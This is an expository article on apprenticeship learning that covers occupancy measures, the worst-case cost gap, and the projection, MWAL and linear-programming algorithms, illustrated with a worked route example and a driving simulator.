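# Apprenticeship learning as a linear program over occupancy measures, and the worst-case cost gap it minimises

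## The problem: doing as well as an expert whose cost function is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the apprentice, learns how to act by watching another, the expert. The apprentice sees the expert's actions but not the cost function, which gives a number for how bad each action is in each situation. The apprentice's task is to do at least as well as the expert by that measure.

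Driving is the usual example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which gave the problem its standard form, lists some of what a driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane. A formal objective would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify the weights. Engineers often adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas showing somebody how to drive is easy.

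When the weights are unknown, the apprentice can plan for the worst case. It considers every cost function the expert might have and picks the way of acting that minimises the largest amount by which its cost could exceed the expert's.

### Decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process is a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has finitely many states and actions, and a distribution ν_0 gives the probability of starting in each state. At every step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s and incurs a cost c(s, a). The process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Costs lie between −1 and 1, and lower is better.

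A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy π gives each action a probability π(a | s) in each state and uses the same probabilities at every step. (A mixed policy draws one stationary policy at the start and keeps to it.) To compare policies one adds up their costs, with later costs counting for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t. The discounted expected cost of π is

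ρ_c(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + γ² c(s_2, a_2) + … ].

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, and ρ_c(π) also lies between −1 and 1.

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A traveller stands at a starting point and can wait there, take a short route or take a long route. Both routes lead to a final state, where the traveller stays for ever at no cost. The discount factor is 1/2. Two costs might matter, time and risk:

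| Choice | Leads to | Time cost | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | the start again | 1 | 0 |
| Short route | the final state | 0 | 1 |
| Long route | the final state | 1/2 | 0 |

In this example, the expert tosses a fair coin at every step it spends at the start. It waits on heads and takes the short route on tails, so it never takes the long route.

### Occupancy measures

Expected cost is an awkward function of the policy, because the action probabilities multiply together along every possible path. It becomes simple after a change of variables. The occupancy measure of π is the discounted share of time that π spends on each state-action pair:

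μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

These shares are nonnegative and sum to 1. If the process stopped with probability 1 − γ after each step, μ_π(s, a) would be the probability that (s, a) was the last pair visited.

The expected cost at step t is the sum over all pairs of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) · c(s, a). Multiplying by (1 − γ)γ^t, adding over t and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

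ρ_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s, a) · c(s, a) = ⟨μ_π, c⟩.

So the expected cost is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the cost, and it is linear in each of them.

In the route example, x, y, v and z are the occupancies of waiting, the short route, the long route and the final state. Under the expert's policy, the traveller is still at the start at step t with probability (1/2)^t, and then waits with probability 1/2, so x = 1/2 · Σ_t (1/2)^t · (1/2)^(t+1) = 1/4 · Σ_t (1/4)^t = 1/3. The same sum gives y = 1/3. The expert never takes the long route, so v = 0, and z = 1/3 because the occupancies sum to 1. The expert's time cost is x + v/2 = 1/3 and the risk cost is y = 1/3.

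Not every list of shares is possible. A traveller cannot spend all the time in the final state, for instance, having started somewhere else. The possible lists are the nonnegative solutions of the flow constraints, one linear equation for each state s:

Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ν_0(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′).

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side adds the share due to starting there and the discounted share due to arriving there. For the route example, the equations reduce to x/2 + y + v = 1/2 and z = y + v, and the expert's numbers satisfy both. Each nonnegative solution comes from some stationary policy, and dividing μ(s, a) by the total for s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s. The expert's probability of waiting, for example, is x/(x + y + v) = 1/2. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that these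 solutions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body. We can therefore search over points in the polytope instead of over policies.

### What the apprentice knows about the cost

With no information at all about the cost, the apprentice could hardly do more than imitate. The usual assumption is that it knows the ingredients of the cost but not the recipe. There are k known basis costs c_1, …, c_k, each between −1 and 1, and the true cost is a weighted average of them:

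c_true = w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k, with every w_i ≥ 0 and w_1 + … + w_k = 1.

The apprentice doesn't know the weights, but it knows that c_true is in the cost class C, the set of all such averages. If k = 1, C contains only one cost function, so c_true is known and the problem is an ordinary decision process.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) introduced this version of the assumption and tested it in a simulator of a busy three-lane highway. The features were speed, collisions and leaving the road. The paper uses rewards. If we convert them to costs and shift them so that the best case is 0, a collision costs 1/2, driving on the grass costs 1/2, and the three speeds cost 1/2, 1/4 and 0, from slowest to fastest. The shift is harmless because occupancies sum to 1, so adding a constant to a cost changes every policy's expected cost by the same amount.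 The designer has to know that, other things being equal, collisions are bad and speed is good, but need not know how to weigh speed against collisions.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, think this assumption need not be restrictive, because in practice the true cost usually depends on a few key properties, and the basis costs may be arbitrarily complicated functions. But Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, point out that finding the list of basis costs is generally not trivial. The list matters because a driver who also cares about passengers' comfort has a true cost outside Syed and Schapire's class, so a guarantee over that class does not apply. Other classes are possible, and the choice affects how useful the guarantee is.

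In the route example, the class of cost functions has one free parameter, the weight w on time, and risk has weight 1 − w. The expert's time and risk costs are both 1/3, so the expert's true cost is 1/3 for every w.

### The worst-case cost gap

If the apprentice knew the cost, it could judge a policy by ρ_c(π) − ρ_c(π_E), the amount by which the policy costs more than the expert's policy π_E. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes this difference, the value gap, as the standard yardstick when a single agent imitates an expert. Without the cost, the apprentice can still compute the largest value that the difference takes over the class. This is the worst-case cost gap:

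gap(π) = max over c in C of [ρ_c(π) − ρ_c(π_E)] = max over c in C of ⟨μ_π − μ_E, c⟩,

where μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The smallest worst-case cost gap that any policy can reach is

α* = min over π of gap(π).

A policy π_A that reaches it is an apprentice policy. Two short steps show why it is worth having.

Suppose that the apprentice could follow the expert's policy if it chose to. Doing so gives a difference of exactly 0 under every cost, and the minimum over all policies cannot be larger than that, so α* ≤ 0. Next, c_true belongs to C, so the difference under c_true is at most the largest difference over C, which for π_A is α*. Together:

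ρ_true(π_A) ≤ ρ_true(π_E) + α* ≤ ρ_true(π_E).

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives the same argument for rewards. The argument does not assume that the expert is good. If the expert is very poor, the bound still holds but is nearly useless, unless α* is well below zero, in which case the apprentice improves on the expert by at least |α*| under every cost in the class. The argument uses the expert's exact occupancy measure, but a finite set of demonstrations provides only an estimate of it. It also requires that the apprentice be able to follow the expert's policy. Otherwise, the left-hand inequality still holds, but α* may be positive.

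The maximum over C looks hard to compute, since C contains infinitely many costs. It is easy for weighted averages. Write g_i for the difference ρ(π) − ρ(π_E) under the basis cost c_i alone. By linearity the difference under the cost with weights w is w_1 g_1 + … + w_k g_k. A weighted average of k numbers never exceeds the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that one has all the weight. Hence

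gap(π) = max(g_1, …, g_k),

and the worst cost is always a single basis cost. For a driver this means somebody who minds only collisions, say, and would happily crawl along the grass to avoid one. Few real drivers are like that. The true difference is the average with the true weights, so it is usually smaller than the bound, and the objective is to that extent conservative.

The table applies this to four policies in the route example. For example, a traveller who takes the long route straight away has v = 1/2 and z = 1/2, so the time cost is 1/4 and the risk cost is 0.

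| Policy | Time cost | Risk cost | Time gap | Risk gap | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always short | 0 | 1/2 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Copy the expert | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always long | 1/4 | 0 | −1/12 | −1/3 | −1/12 |

Always taking the short route would do very well if only time mattered, but its worst-case gap is positive because risk might matter instead. Always taking the long route beats the expert on both time and risk, so α* is at most −1/12 here. A policy that mixes the two routes might do better still.

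Much of the literature uses rewards, where higher is better, and leaves out the factor 1 − γ. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), for example, uses the identity (1 − γ) J(π) = ⟨μ_π, r⟩, where r is a reward and J is an unnormalised value. Under this convention the optimum is v* = −α*/(1 − γ), which is zero or positive when α* is zero or negative. With γ = 1/2, a gap of −1/12 in normalised cost is an advantage of 1/6 in total discounted reward.

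### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression, meaning a sum of variables each multiplied by a constant, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems exactly even when they are fairly large. A decision process with a known cost is already a linear program, which minimises ⟨μ, c⟩ over all μ ≥ 0 that satisfy the flow constraints. If time and risk each have weight 1/2 in the route example, waiting costs 1/2, the short route 1/2 and the long route 1/4. The program then minimises x/2 + y/2 + v/4 subject to x/2 + y + v = 1/2, z = y + v and nonnegativity. The minimum is 1/8, reached by always taking the long route (v = 1/2).

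To prove that no policy costs less than 1/8, we can multiply the equation x/2 + y + v = 1/2 by 1/4, which gives x/8 + y/4 + v/4 = 1/8. Each coefficient on the left is no larger than the matching coefficient in the cost, and the variables are nonnegative, so every policy costs at least 1/8. The dual of a linear program is the problem of finding the multipliers, one for each constraint of the original program, that prove the best bound of this kind. Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound, and when the original program has a finite optimum, the best bound equals it. In a decision process there is one multiplier for each state, and Junca and Leiva note that at the optimum the multipliers form the value function, the lowest expected cost from each state onwards. The multiplier 1/4 above is the best policy's cost from the start onwards, before normalisation. The equation z = y + v has a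 multiplier of 0, which is the cost of being in the final state.

### Copying actions and inferring costs

The more obvious way to learn from an expert is behaviour cloning, which uses the demonstrations to fit a rule that predicts the expert's action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is simple. Its well-known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert rarely visited, where its predictions are worse, which leads to further mistakes. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot crossing a city. It can copy a right turn at a junction on the expert's route, but this does not help it at a junction the expert never reached. An apprentice that minimises the worst-case gap is better placed, because it is given the basis costs of every state, visited or not, and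 accounts for where its own actions lead. However, it needs information about transitions that plain behaviour cloning does not. Syed and colleagues take the transition probabilities P as known, and Kamoutsi and colleagues require at least a simulator to draw transitions from.

A policy that copies the expert perfectly can do no better than the expert. In the route example, such a policy has a gap of 0, while the always-long policy has a lower gap of −1/12 and uses an action that appears in no demonstration. An apprentice policy can therefore look quite unlike the expert's, which may or may not be what the designer wanted.

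Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers the cost and then finds the best policy for it. This is difficult because behaviour seldom determines the cost. Gammelli and colleagues mention the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The ambiguity remains even when the cost must be a weighted average. Suppose a different traveller always chooses the short route. This policy is optimal for any weight w on time of at least 2/3. An apprentice that infers w = 2/3 finds the two routes equally good and may take the long one. If the true weight is 1, the apprentice's cost is then 1/4, while the expert's is 0. Minimising the worst-case gap rules this out because, with this expert, the short route has a gap of 0 and any policy that waits or takes the long route has a positive time gap.

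The coin-tossing expert presents the opposite problem, because no cost in the class makes it optimal. Always taking the long route has cost w/4, which is at most 1/4, while the expert's cost is 1/3 under every weighting. A method that looks for a cost under which the expert is optimal will therefore find none, but the worst-case gap is still well defined. Abbeel and Ng had already seen that an apprentice can match an expert's performance without recovering the true reward. Their algorithm still makes a series of guesses at the reward, however, and solves a complete decision process for each guess.

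## From matching the expert to a game against the worst cost: the algorithms of 2004 and 2007

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm and Syed and Schapire's 2007 algorithm have the same two computationally demanding steps. Both repeatedly solve a decision process for some weighting of the basis costs, then compute the basis costs of the resulting policy. They differ in which weightings they allow and how they choose the next one, and these differences determine whether the apprentice can do better than the expert.

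### Matching the expert's basis costs

Let m(π) be the list of a policy's expected costs under c_1, …, c_k, and let m_E be the expert's list. In the route example, m_E = (1/3, 1/3), where the first entry is for time and the second is for risk. Two policies with the same list have the same expected cost under every weighting of c_1, …, c_k, so an apprentice that matches m_E matches the expert's true cost without knowing the weights.

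Abbeel and Ng turn this into an algorithm called the projection method. It maintains a mixed policy, whose list is m̄, and can start from any policy.

1. Use the numbers m̄ − m_E as the weights of a trial cost. A basis cost on which the mixed policy exceeds the expert gets a positive weight, and one on which it falls below the expert gets a negative weight. The expert therefore does better than the mixed policy under the trial cost.
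2. Find the optimal policy π for the trial cost and compute m(π).
3. Find the point nearest to m_E on the line from m̄ to m(π). Shift probability towards π until the mixed policy's list is at that point.
4. Stop if the distance from m̄ to m_E is at most ε. Otherwise return to step 1.

Abbeel and Ng compute the mixture at the end, using a quadratic program. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) update the mixture at every step, as above, so they don't need the quadratic program.

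Here is the method on the route example, starting from the policy that always takes the long route:

| Step | Policy found | Time cost of the mixture | Risk cost of the mixture | Distance to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Always long | 0.25 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | Always short | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Always wait | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Always short | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Always wait | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

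The mixture slowly approaches (1/3, 1/3). An exact match puts probability 1/3 on always waiting, 2/3 on always taking the short route and 0 on the long route.

Abbeel and Ng also give a max-margin version, which finds the weights, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates one point from a set of others. In the route example, this version would stop after step 2, because it then has all three deterministic policies and can mix them to match the expert exactly.

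### Why a bad expert gives a bad apprentice

Suppose that the mixed policy ψ ends within distance ε of the expert, and that the absolute values of the true weights w add up to at most 1. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|ρ_true(ψ) − ρ_true(π_E)| = |w · (m(ψ) − m_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖m(ψ) − m_E‖ ≤ ε.

This guarantee bounds an absolute value, so, as Syed and Schapire point out, the apprentice will do neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

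The table shows that the starting policy was already better than the expert on both time and risk, and that the algorithm made it worse. Abbeel and Ng's weights can have either sign, so the method allows for a traveller who likes delay and danger. With a weight of −1/3 on time and −2/3 on risk, the coin-tossing expert is optimal, and nothing in the method's input rules those weights out.

Faithful copying is sometimes what the designer wants. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 iterations per style and chose a policy by inspection. The apprentice closely imitated even the terrible driving of the collision-seeking style, spending about 13% of the time in collision, compared with about 12% for the demonstrator.

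The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues presents a max-margin version that returns the single policy that best matches the expert, instead of a mixture. In the route example, no deterministic policy matches the expert. The closest one always takes the long route, at a distance of 0.34. The textbook also notes that if the expert is suboptimal, the optimisation may return only zero weights and a zero margin. This is a problem for recovering the expert's cost but not for matching the expert, because a zero margin means that a mixture of the policies found so far already matches.

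### The projection method as a Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimises a convex function over a convex set. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point, finds the point in the set that minimises the linear function with those coefficients, and moves part of the way there. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed that the projection method is Frank-Wolfe applied to the function ½‖m − m_E‖². The gradient at m̄ is m̄ − m_E, which gives the trial weights, and minimising a linear function over all attainable lists means solving a decision process.

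The name "projection method" is therefore unfortunate, because the algorithm's advantage is that it avoids projecting directly onto the set of attainable lists, which can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) note that the supplement to the 2004 paper already suggested this reading. They also identify the max-margin version with the "fully corrective" form of Frank-Wolfe, which re-optimises the whole mixture at every step and has a better theoretical convergence rate. They say the 2004 experiments showed the same advantage, but Abbeel and Ng reported that the two versions had similar speeds on a 128 by 128 grid, with the projection version slightly ahead.

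The new reading improved the known convergence rate. With ε in normalised cost, Abbeel and Ng had proved that a number of steps of order (k/ε²) log(k/ε) is enough. Standard results on Frank-Wolfe remove the logarithm and leave k/ε². One can get this from Abbeel and Ng's own argument. If d_n is the distance to the expert after n steps, their proof shows that

d_{n+1}² ≤ d_n² · k/(k + d_n²).

They then assume that every step makes the slowest possible progress, which produces the logarithm. Taking reciprocals instead gives 1/d_{n+1}² ≥ 1/d_n² + 1/k. Hence d_n² ≤ k/n, so k/ε² steps suffice.

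The method does much better for small ε when it is modified to allow "away steps". Ordinary steps only add policies to the mixture, so an unhelpful early policy loses its probability slowly. In the table's run, always taking the long route still has probability 0.33 after four steps, although the exact match does not use it. An away step moves the mixture directly away from such a policy. The modified method takes the same first four steps, then an away step that cuts the long route's probability to below 0.01 and the distance from 0.11 to 0.011. An ordinary fifth step would only reduce the distance to 0.10.

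With away steps, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so the number of steps grows only as log(1/ε). The factor depends on the shape of the set of attainable lists and can be close to 1. For the route example, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per step in the squared distance, which shrinks much faster in practice. Away steps were clearly faster in Zahavy and colleagues' experiments on a small grid and a car simulator. They bring the apprentice to the expert's costs sooner, whether those costs are low or high.

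### A game against an adversary

Syed and Schapire changed the goal from matching the expert to minimising the worst-case cost gap. They allow only weighted averages of the basis costs, with no negative weights.

This is a zero-sum game. An adversary chooses the weights w, a probability distribution over the k basis costs, and the apprentice chooses a mixed policy ψ, a distribution over the deterministic policies. The apprentice's loss, which is the adversary's gain, is w · (m(ψ) − m_E). The payoff matrix therefore has k rows and one column for each deterministic policy. Each entry is a policy's gap under one basis cost, such as the gap of 2/3 on the time cost for the policy of always waiting.

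In the definition of α*, the apprentice commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst weights. Moving first looks like a disadvantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it is none, provided that both players may randomise:

α* = min_ψ max_w w · (m(ψ) − m_E) = max_w min_ψ w · (m(ψ) − m_E).

We can check this on the route example. Suppose the apprentice moves first and takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise. Its time cost is (1 − p)/4 and its risk cost is p/2. Raising p increases the risk cost and lowering it increases the time cost, so the best choice makes them equal. This happens at p = 1/3, where both costs are 1/6 and both gaps are 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6. Waiting cannot help, because the long route has a lower time cost than waiting and is also free of risk.

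Now suppose the adversary moves first, with weight w on time. The short route costs (1 − w)/2 and the long route w/4, so the short route is the best reply when w is above 2/3 and the long route when w is below it. The adversary does best at w = 2/3, where both routes cost 1/6, again 1/6 less than the expert's cost. So α* = −1/6, twice the advantage that always taking the long route guarantees.

The exchange is useful because an apprentice that moves second faces an ordinary decision process with a known cost. Such a process always has a deterministic optimal policy, which costs no more than the expert's policy. Syed and Schapire use this to show that α* ≤ 0 even when the expert randomises at every step and the apprentice may only mix deterministic policies. Any further gain, with α* below zero, comes from the designer knowing the sign of each basis cost. If the designer adds the negative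 of every basis cost to the list, α* returns to 0 and the apprentice has to imitate the expert again.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A linear program can solve a matrix game, but this matrix is usually far too large. With only ten states and four actions, it has 4^10 columns, more than a million. Syed and Schapire therefore used a method for repeated games from Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). A player using this method has an average loss close to that of the best fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does.

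Syed and Schapire give the method to the adversary, who has only k basis costs to choose from. The apprentice just makes its best reply in each round. They call the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. In normalised costs it runs as follows:

1. Take as input the decision process without its cost, the basis costs and an estimate of m_E.
2. Fix a number of rounds T and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is less than 1.
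3. Define a score for each basis cost, G_i = (2 − g_i)/4, where g_i is the apprentice's gap on c_i. Gaps lie between −2 and 2, so scores lie between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the apprentice does well on c_i.
4. Give every basis cost the weight W_i = 1.
5. At the start of each round, divide the weights by their sum to get w.
6. Find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for the cost w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k.
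7. Compute that policy's basis costs, and from them its scores.
8. Multiply each W_i by β to the power G_i, and begin the next round at line 5.
9. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Line 8 shrinks every weight, but most for the basis costs on which the apprentice's latest policy did well. After line 5 rescales the weights, the adversary puts more weight on the basis costs on which that policy did badly.

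Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues give a short proof of the guarantee, written for rewards. Let w_t be the weights in round t and g_t the list of gaps of that round's policy.

- The policy is a best reply to w_t, and α* is the most that an adversary who moves first can secure, so w_t · g_t ≤ α* in every round.
- By Freund and Schapire's result, the adversary's average payoff is at most r_T below what the best fixed weights would have earned against the same policies. This shortfall r_T is of order √(ln k / T).
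- The best fixed weights would have earned exactly the worst-case gap of the final mixture, since the mixture plays the T policies equally often.

Together these give gap(ψ) ≤ α* + r_T. Freund and Schapire's analysis also proves the minimax theorem. It shows that the apprentice's cost gap when it moves first is at most its cost gap when it moves second, plus r_T. Since r_T goes to zero as T grows, neither order of play has an advantage in the limit.

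With an exact solver and basis costs that can express the true cost, Syed and Schapire's theorem asks for about 40 ln k / ε² rounds. With high probability, given enough demonstrations, the apprentice then satisfies

ρ_true(ψ) ≤ ρ_true(π_E) + α* + ε.

This bound is one-sided, so it does not hold the apprentice to a bad expert's performance. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds is of order log k, against k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Going from 10 basis costs to 1,000 at ε = 0.1 multiplies the MWAL bound by 3 and Abbeel and Ng's by 200. Both algorithms do the same heavy computation in each round, so fewer rounds mean less computation. But the number of rounds MWAL needs must still grow as 1/ε², because it relies on a method that learns from repeated play. Away steps are therefore attractive when there are few basis costs and the designer wants a very precise match.

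Imperfect computation loosens the guarantee gradually. The solver's error in line 6 and twice the error in the computed basis costs add to ε. If no weighted average of the basis costs equals the true cost, the guarantee loosens further by twice the largest error of the best-fitting average.

Syed and Schapire remark that at least one of the T policies must satisfy the guarantee by itself, because an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. In the route example, the short route satisfies it if only time matters, and the long route does if only risk matters. The apprentice does not know which case it is in, so it needs the mixture or a single stationary policy with the same expected costs. Syed and colleagues later showed how to construct such a policy.

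### MWAL on the route example

Both weights start at 1/2. The time weight is below 2/3, so the apprentice takes the long route. Its gaps are −1/12 on time and −1/3 on risk. Because it does worse on time than on risk, the time weight rises a little each round until it passes 2/3 and the short route becomes the best reply. The short route does badly on risk, so the time weight falls again. One round of the short route reverses the weight change from two rounds of the long route, so from then on the apprentice repeats the pattern short, long, long.

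| Rounds | Share of rounds on the short route | Worst-case gap of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | −0.083 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | −0.141 |
| 10,000 | 30.2% | −0.159 |
| Optimum | 33.3% | −0.167 |

The final mixture includes the long routes from the early rounds, so the short route's share approaches 1/3 from below. With 100 rounds, the short route never appears because the time weight does not pass 2/3 soon enough. Running ten times as many rounds divides the remaining shortfall by about 3.2, consistent with the 1/√T in the bound. The bound is loose here, since for 10,000 rounds it allows a shortfall of 0.053, while the actual shortfall is 0.008.

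The average over the rounds converges to the optimal mixture, but no single round's policy comes close to it. Each of these policies is deterministic, and the last is no better than the others.

### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in their highway simulator using demonstrations from two experts, and also tested MWAL with no demonstrations. The "fast" expert drives at top speed and is indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drives as slowly as possible and tries to hit cars and leave the road.

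| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduces each expert to the last printed digit, including the expert's faults, while MWAL improves on both experts. The theory predicts the improvement over the bad expert, because the apprentice can beat that expert on speed, collisions and staying on the road at the same time, which puts α* well below zero.

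The fast expert drives at top speed and never leaves the road, so no policy can do better on those two basis costs. The worst-case gap therefore can't be negative. An exact copy of the expert makes it zero, which means that α* = 0 and the copy is already optimal for the worst case. MWAL still halved the collisions, which its guarantee does not require, probably because the adversary's weights never reach zero. Each round's policy is optimal for a cost that gives collisions some weight, so it avoids them wherever it can do so without slowing down. The experiment was small and used a toy simulator, but it suggests that the algorithm can do better than its objective requires.

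### Learning without an expert

The last row of the table comes from a variant that needs no demonstrations. Syed and Schapire set m_E to zero and leave the rest of MWAL unchanged. The apprentice then minimises its largest basis cost rather than its largest excess over the expert's, and the iteration bound stays the same.

On the route example, this variant also takes the short route with probability 1/3, but only because the expert's time and risk costs are equal, and subtracting the same number from both costs doesn't change which policy is best. If the expert always took the short route, an apprentice that watched the expert would do the same, while the one without demonstrations would still mix routes. The demonstration gives each basis cost its own benchmark, so an expert who accepts risk to save time sets a benchmark that is hard to beat on time and easy to beat on risk.

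Without such benchmarks, the answer depends on where the designer puts the zero of each scale. Suppose the designer lowers the time cost by 1/4 for every state and action. This shift cancels in the difference when there is an expert, but without one, the long route now has time and risk costs of 0, and always taking it becomes the unique best policy.

Syed and Schapire report that the apprentice drove as fast as it could without risking collisions or leaving the road, and they call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, but it is one of several. In their reward units, the speed feature never falls below 1/2, and the collision and off-road features never rise above 1/2. Every policy that avoids all collisions and stays on the road is therefore optimal, even at the slowest speed. If they had scaled the features as costs with zero for the best case, slow driving would have counted as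 badly as a permanent collision, and the worst-case policy would have driven faster at some risk of collision.

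## The linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire

MWAL approaches α* only as the number of rounds grows. It solves a complete decision process in every round and returns a mixture of policies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire's 2008 paper replaces this with one linear program, whose solution attains α* exactly and gives a single stationary policy. The program works because its flow constraints are satisfied by exactly the occupancy measures of stationary policies.

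### The flow constraints and their theorem

The flow constraint for a state s sets Σ_a μ(s, a), the share of time spent in s, equal to the share due to starting there plus the discounted share due to arriving there. Adding these equations over all states gives Σμ = (1 − γ) + γ Σμ, so every solution sums to 1 without a separate constraint. Syed and colleagues prove a theorem with two directions:

- If μ satisfies the flow constraints, it is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} μ(s, a′).
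- If μ is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, it satisfies the flow constraints, and the same division recovers the policy.

The proof goes through a finer set of equations, one for each state-action pair, which depend on a chosen policy π:

μ(s, a) = π(a | s) · [ (1 − γ) ν_0(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) ].

We can show that the occupancy measure of π solves these equations by splitting its defining sum into step 0 and the later steps. Step 0 contributes (1 − γ) ν_0(s) π(a | s). To be at (s, a) at step t + 1, the process must be at some pair (s′, a′) at step t, move to s with probability P(s | s′, a′), and then choose a with probability π(a | s). Summing the discounted probabilities over all t gives the second term, whose factor of γ comes from the extra step.

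There is also no other solution. The equations have the form Aμ = b with A = I − γQ, where Q holds the probabilities π(a | s) P(s | s′, a′) of moving from (s′, a′) to (s, a). Each column of Q sums to 1, because the process must move from (s′, a′) to some pair. If the diagonal entry of Q in a column is q, the diagonal entry of A there is 1 − γq, which exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, γ(1 − q), by 1 − γ. This holds in every column, so A is strictly diagonally dominant and therefore invertible.

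To see that the solution is unique, let d be the difference between two solutions, so that d = γQd. Taking absolute values and summing over all pairs gives Σ|d| ≤ γ Σ|d|, because the columns of Q sum to 1. Since γ < 1, d must be zero.

Any μ that satisfies the flow constraints defines a policy π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} μ(s, a′). The denominator equals the right-hand side of the flow constraint for s, which is the square bracket in the finer equations. So μ(s, a) is π(a | s) times the bracket, which means μ solves the finer equations for π. Their only solution is the occupancy measure of π, so μ is that measure. Conversely, summing the finer equations over the actions in s gives the flow constraint, because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1.

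For the coin-tossing expert in the route example, the finer equation for waiting is x = 1/2 · (1/2 + x/2), which gives x = 1/3. The infinite sum over time steps gives the same value, but we don't need to compute it if we solve the equation.

The division fails in a state with zero occupancy, such as the final state for a traveller who always waits. This does no harm, because any action can be chosen in such a state without changing the measure, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes for processes with a fixed number of steps. Junca and Leiva avoid the case by assuming that the process can start in every state.

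The theorem predates the 2008 paper. Syed and colleagues cite an equivalent result in a 2002 handbook, and Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros take it from Puterman's 1994 textbook. The 2008 paper adds a short proof and applies the theorem to apprenticeship learning.

### From a mixed policy to a stationary one

Suppose a mixed policy draws policy π_j with probability λ_j, and μ_j is the occupancy measure of π_j. The average μ̂ = Σ_j λ_j μ_j is nonnegative and satisfies the flow constraints, because these are linear. By the theorem, μ̂ is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which division recovers:

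π̂(a | s) = Σ_j λ_j μ_j(s, a) / Σ_{a′} Σ_j λ_j μ_j(s, a′).

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so π̂ has the same expected cost as the mixture under every cost function, and the mixture can be converted to π̂ without knowing the true cost.

The mixture that exactly matches the coin-tossing expert assigns probability 1/3 to the policy of always waiting and 2/3 to the policy of always taking the short route. Always waiting has x = 1, and always taking the short route has y = z = 1/2. Their weighted average is x = y = z = 1/3, so the stationary policy waits with probability x/(x + y) = 1/2, which is the expert's own policy.

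Averaging the action probabilities instead would give a traveller who waits with probability 1/3 at each step. That traveller has a time cost of 1/5 and a risk cost of 2/5, not 1/3 each. The conversion must give a policy more weight in the states where it spends more time, and a traveller who always waits spends all its time at the start.

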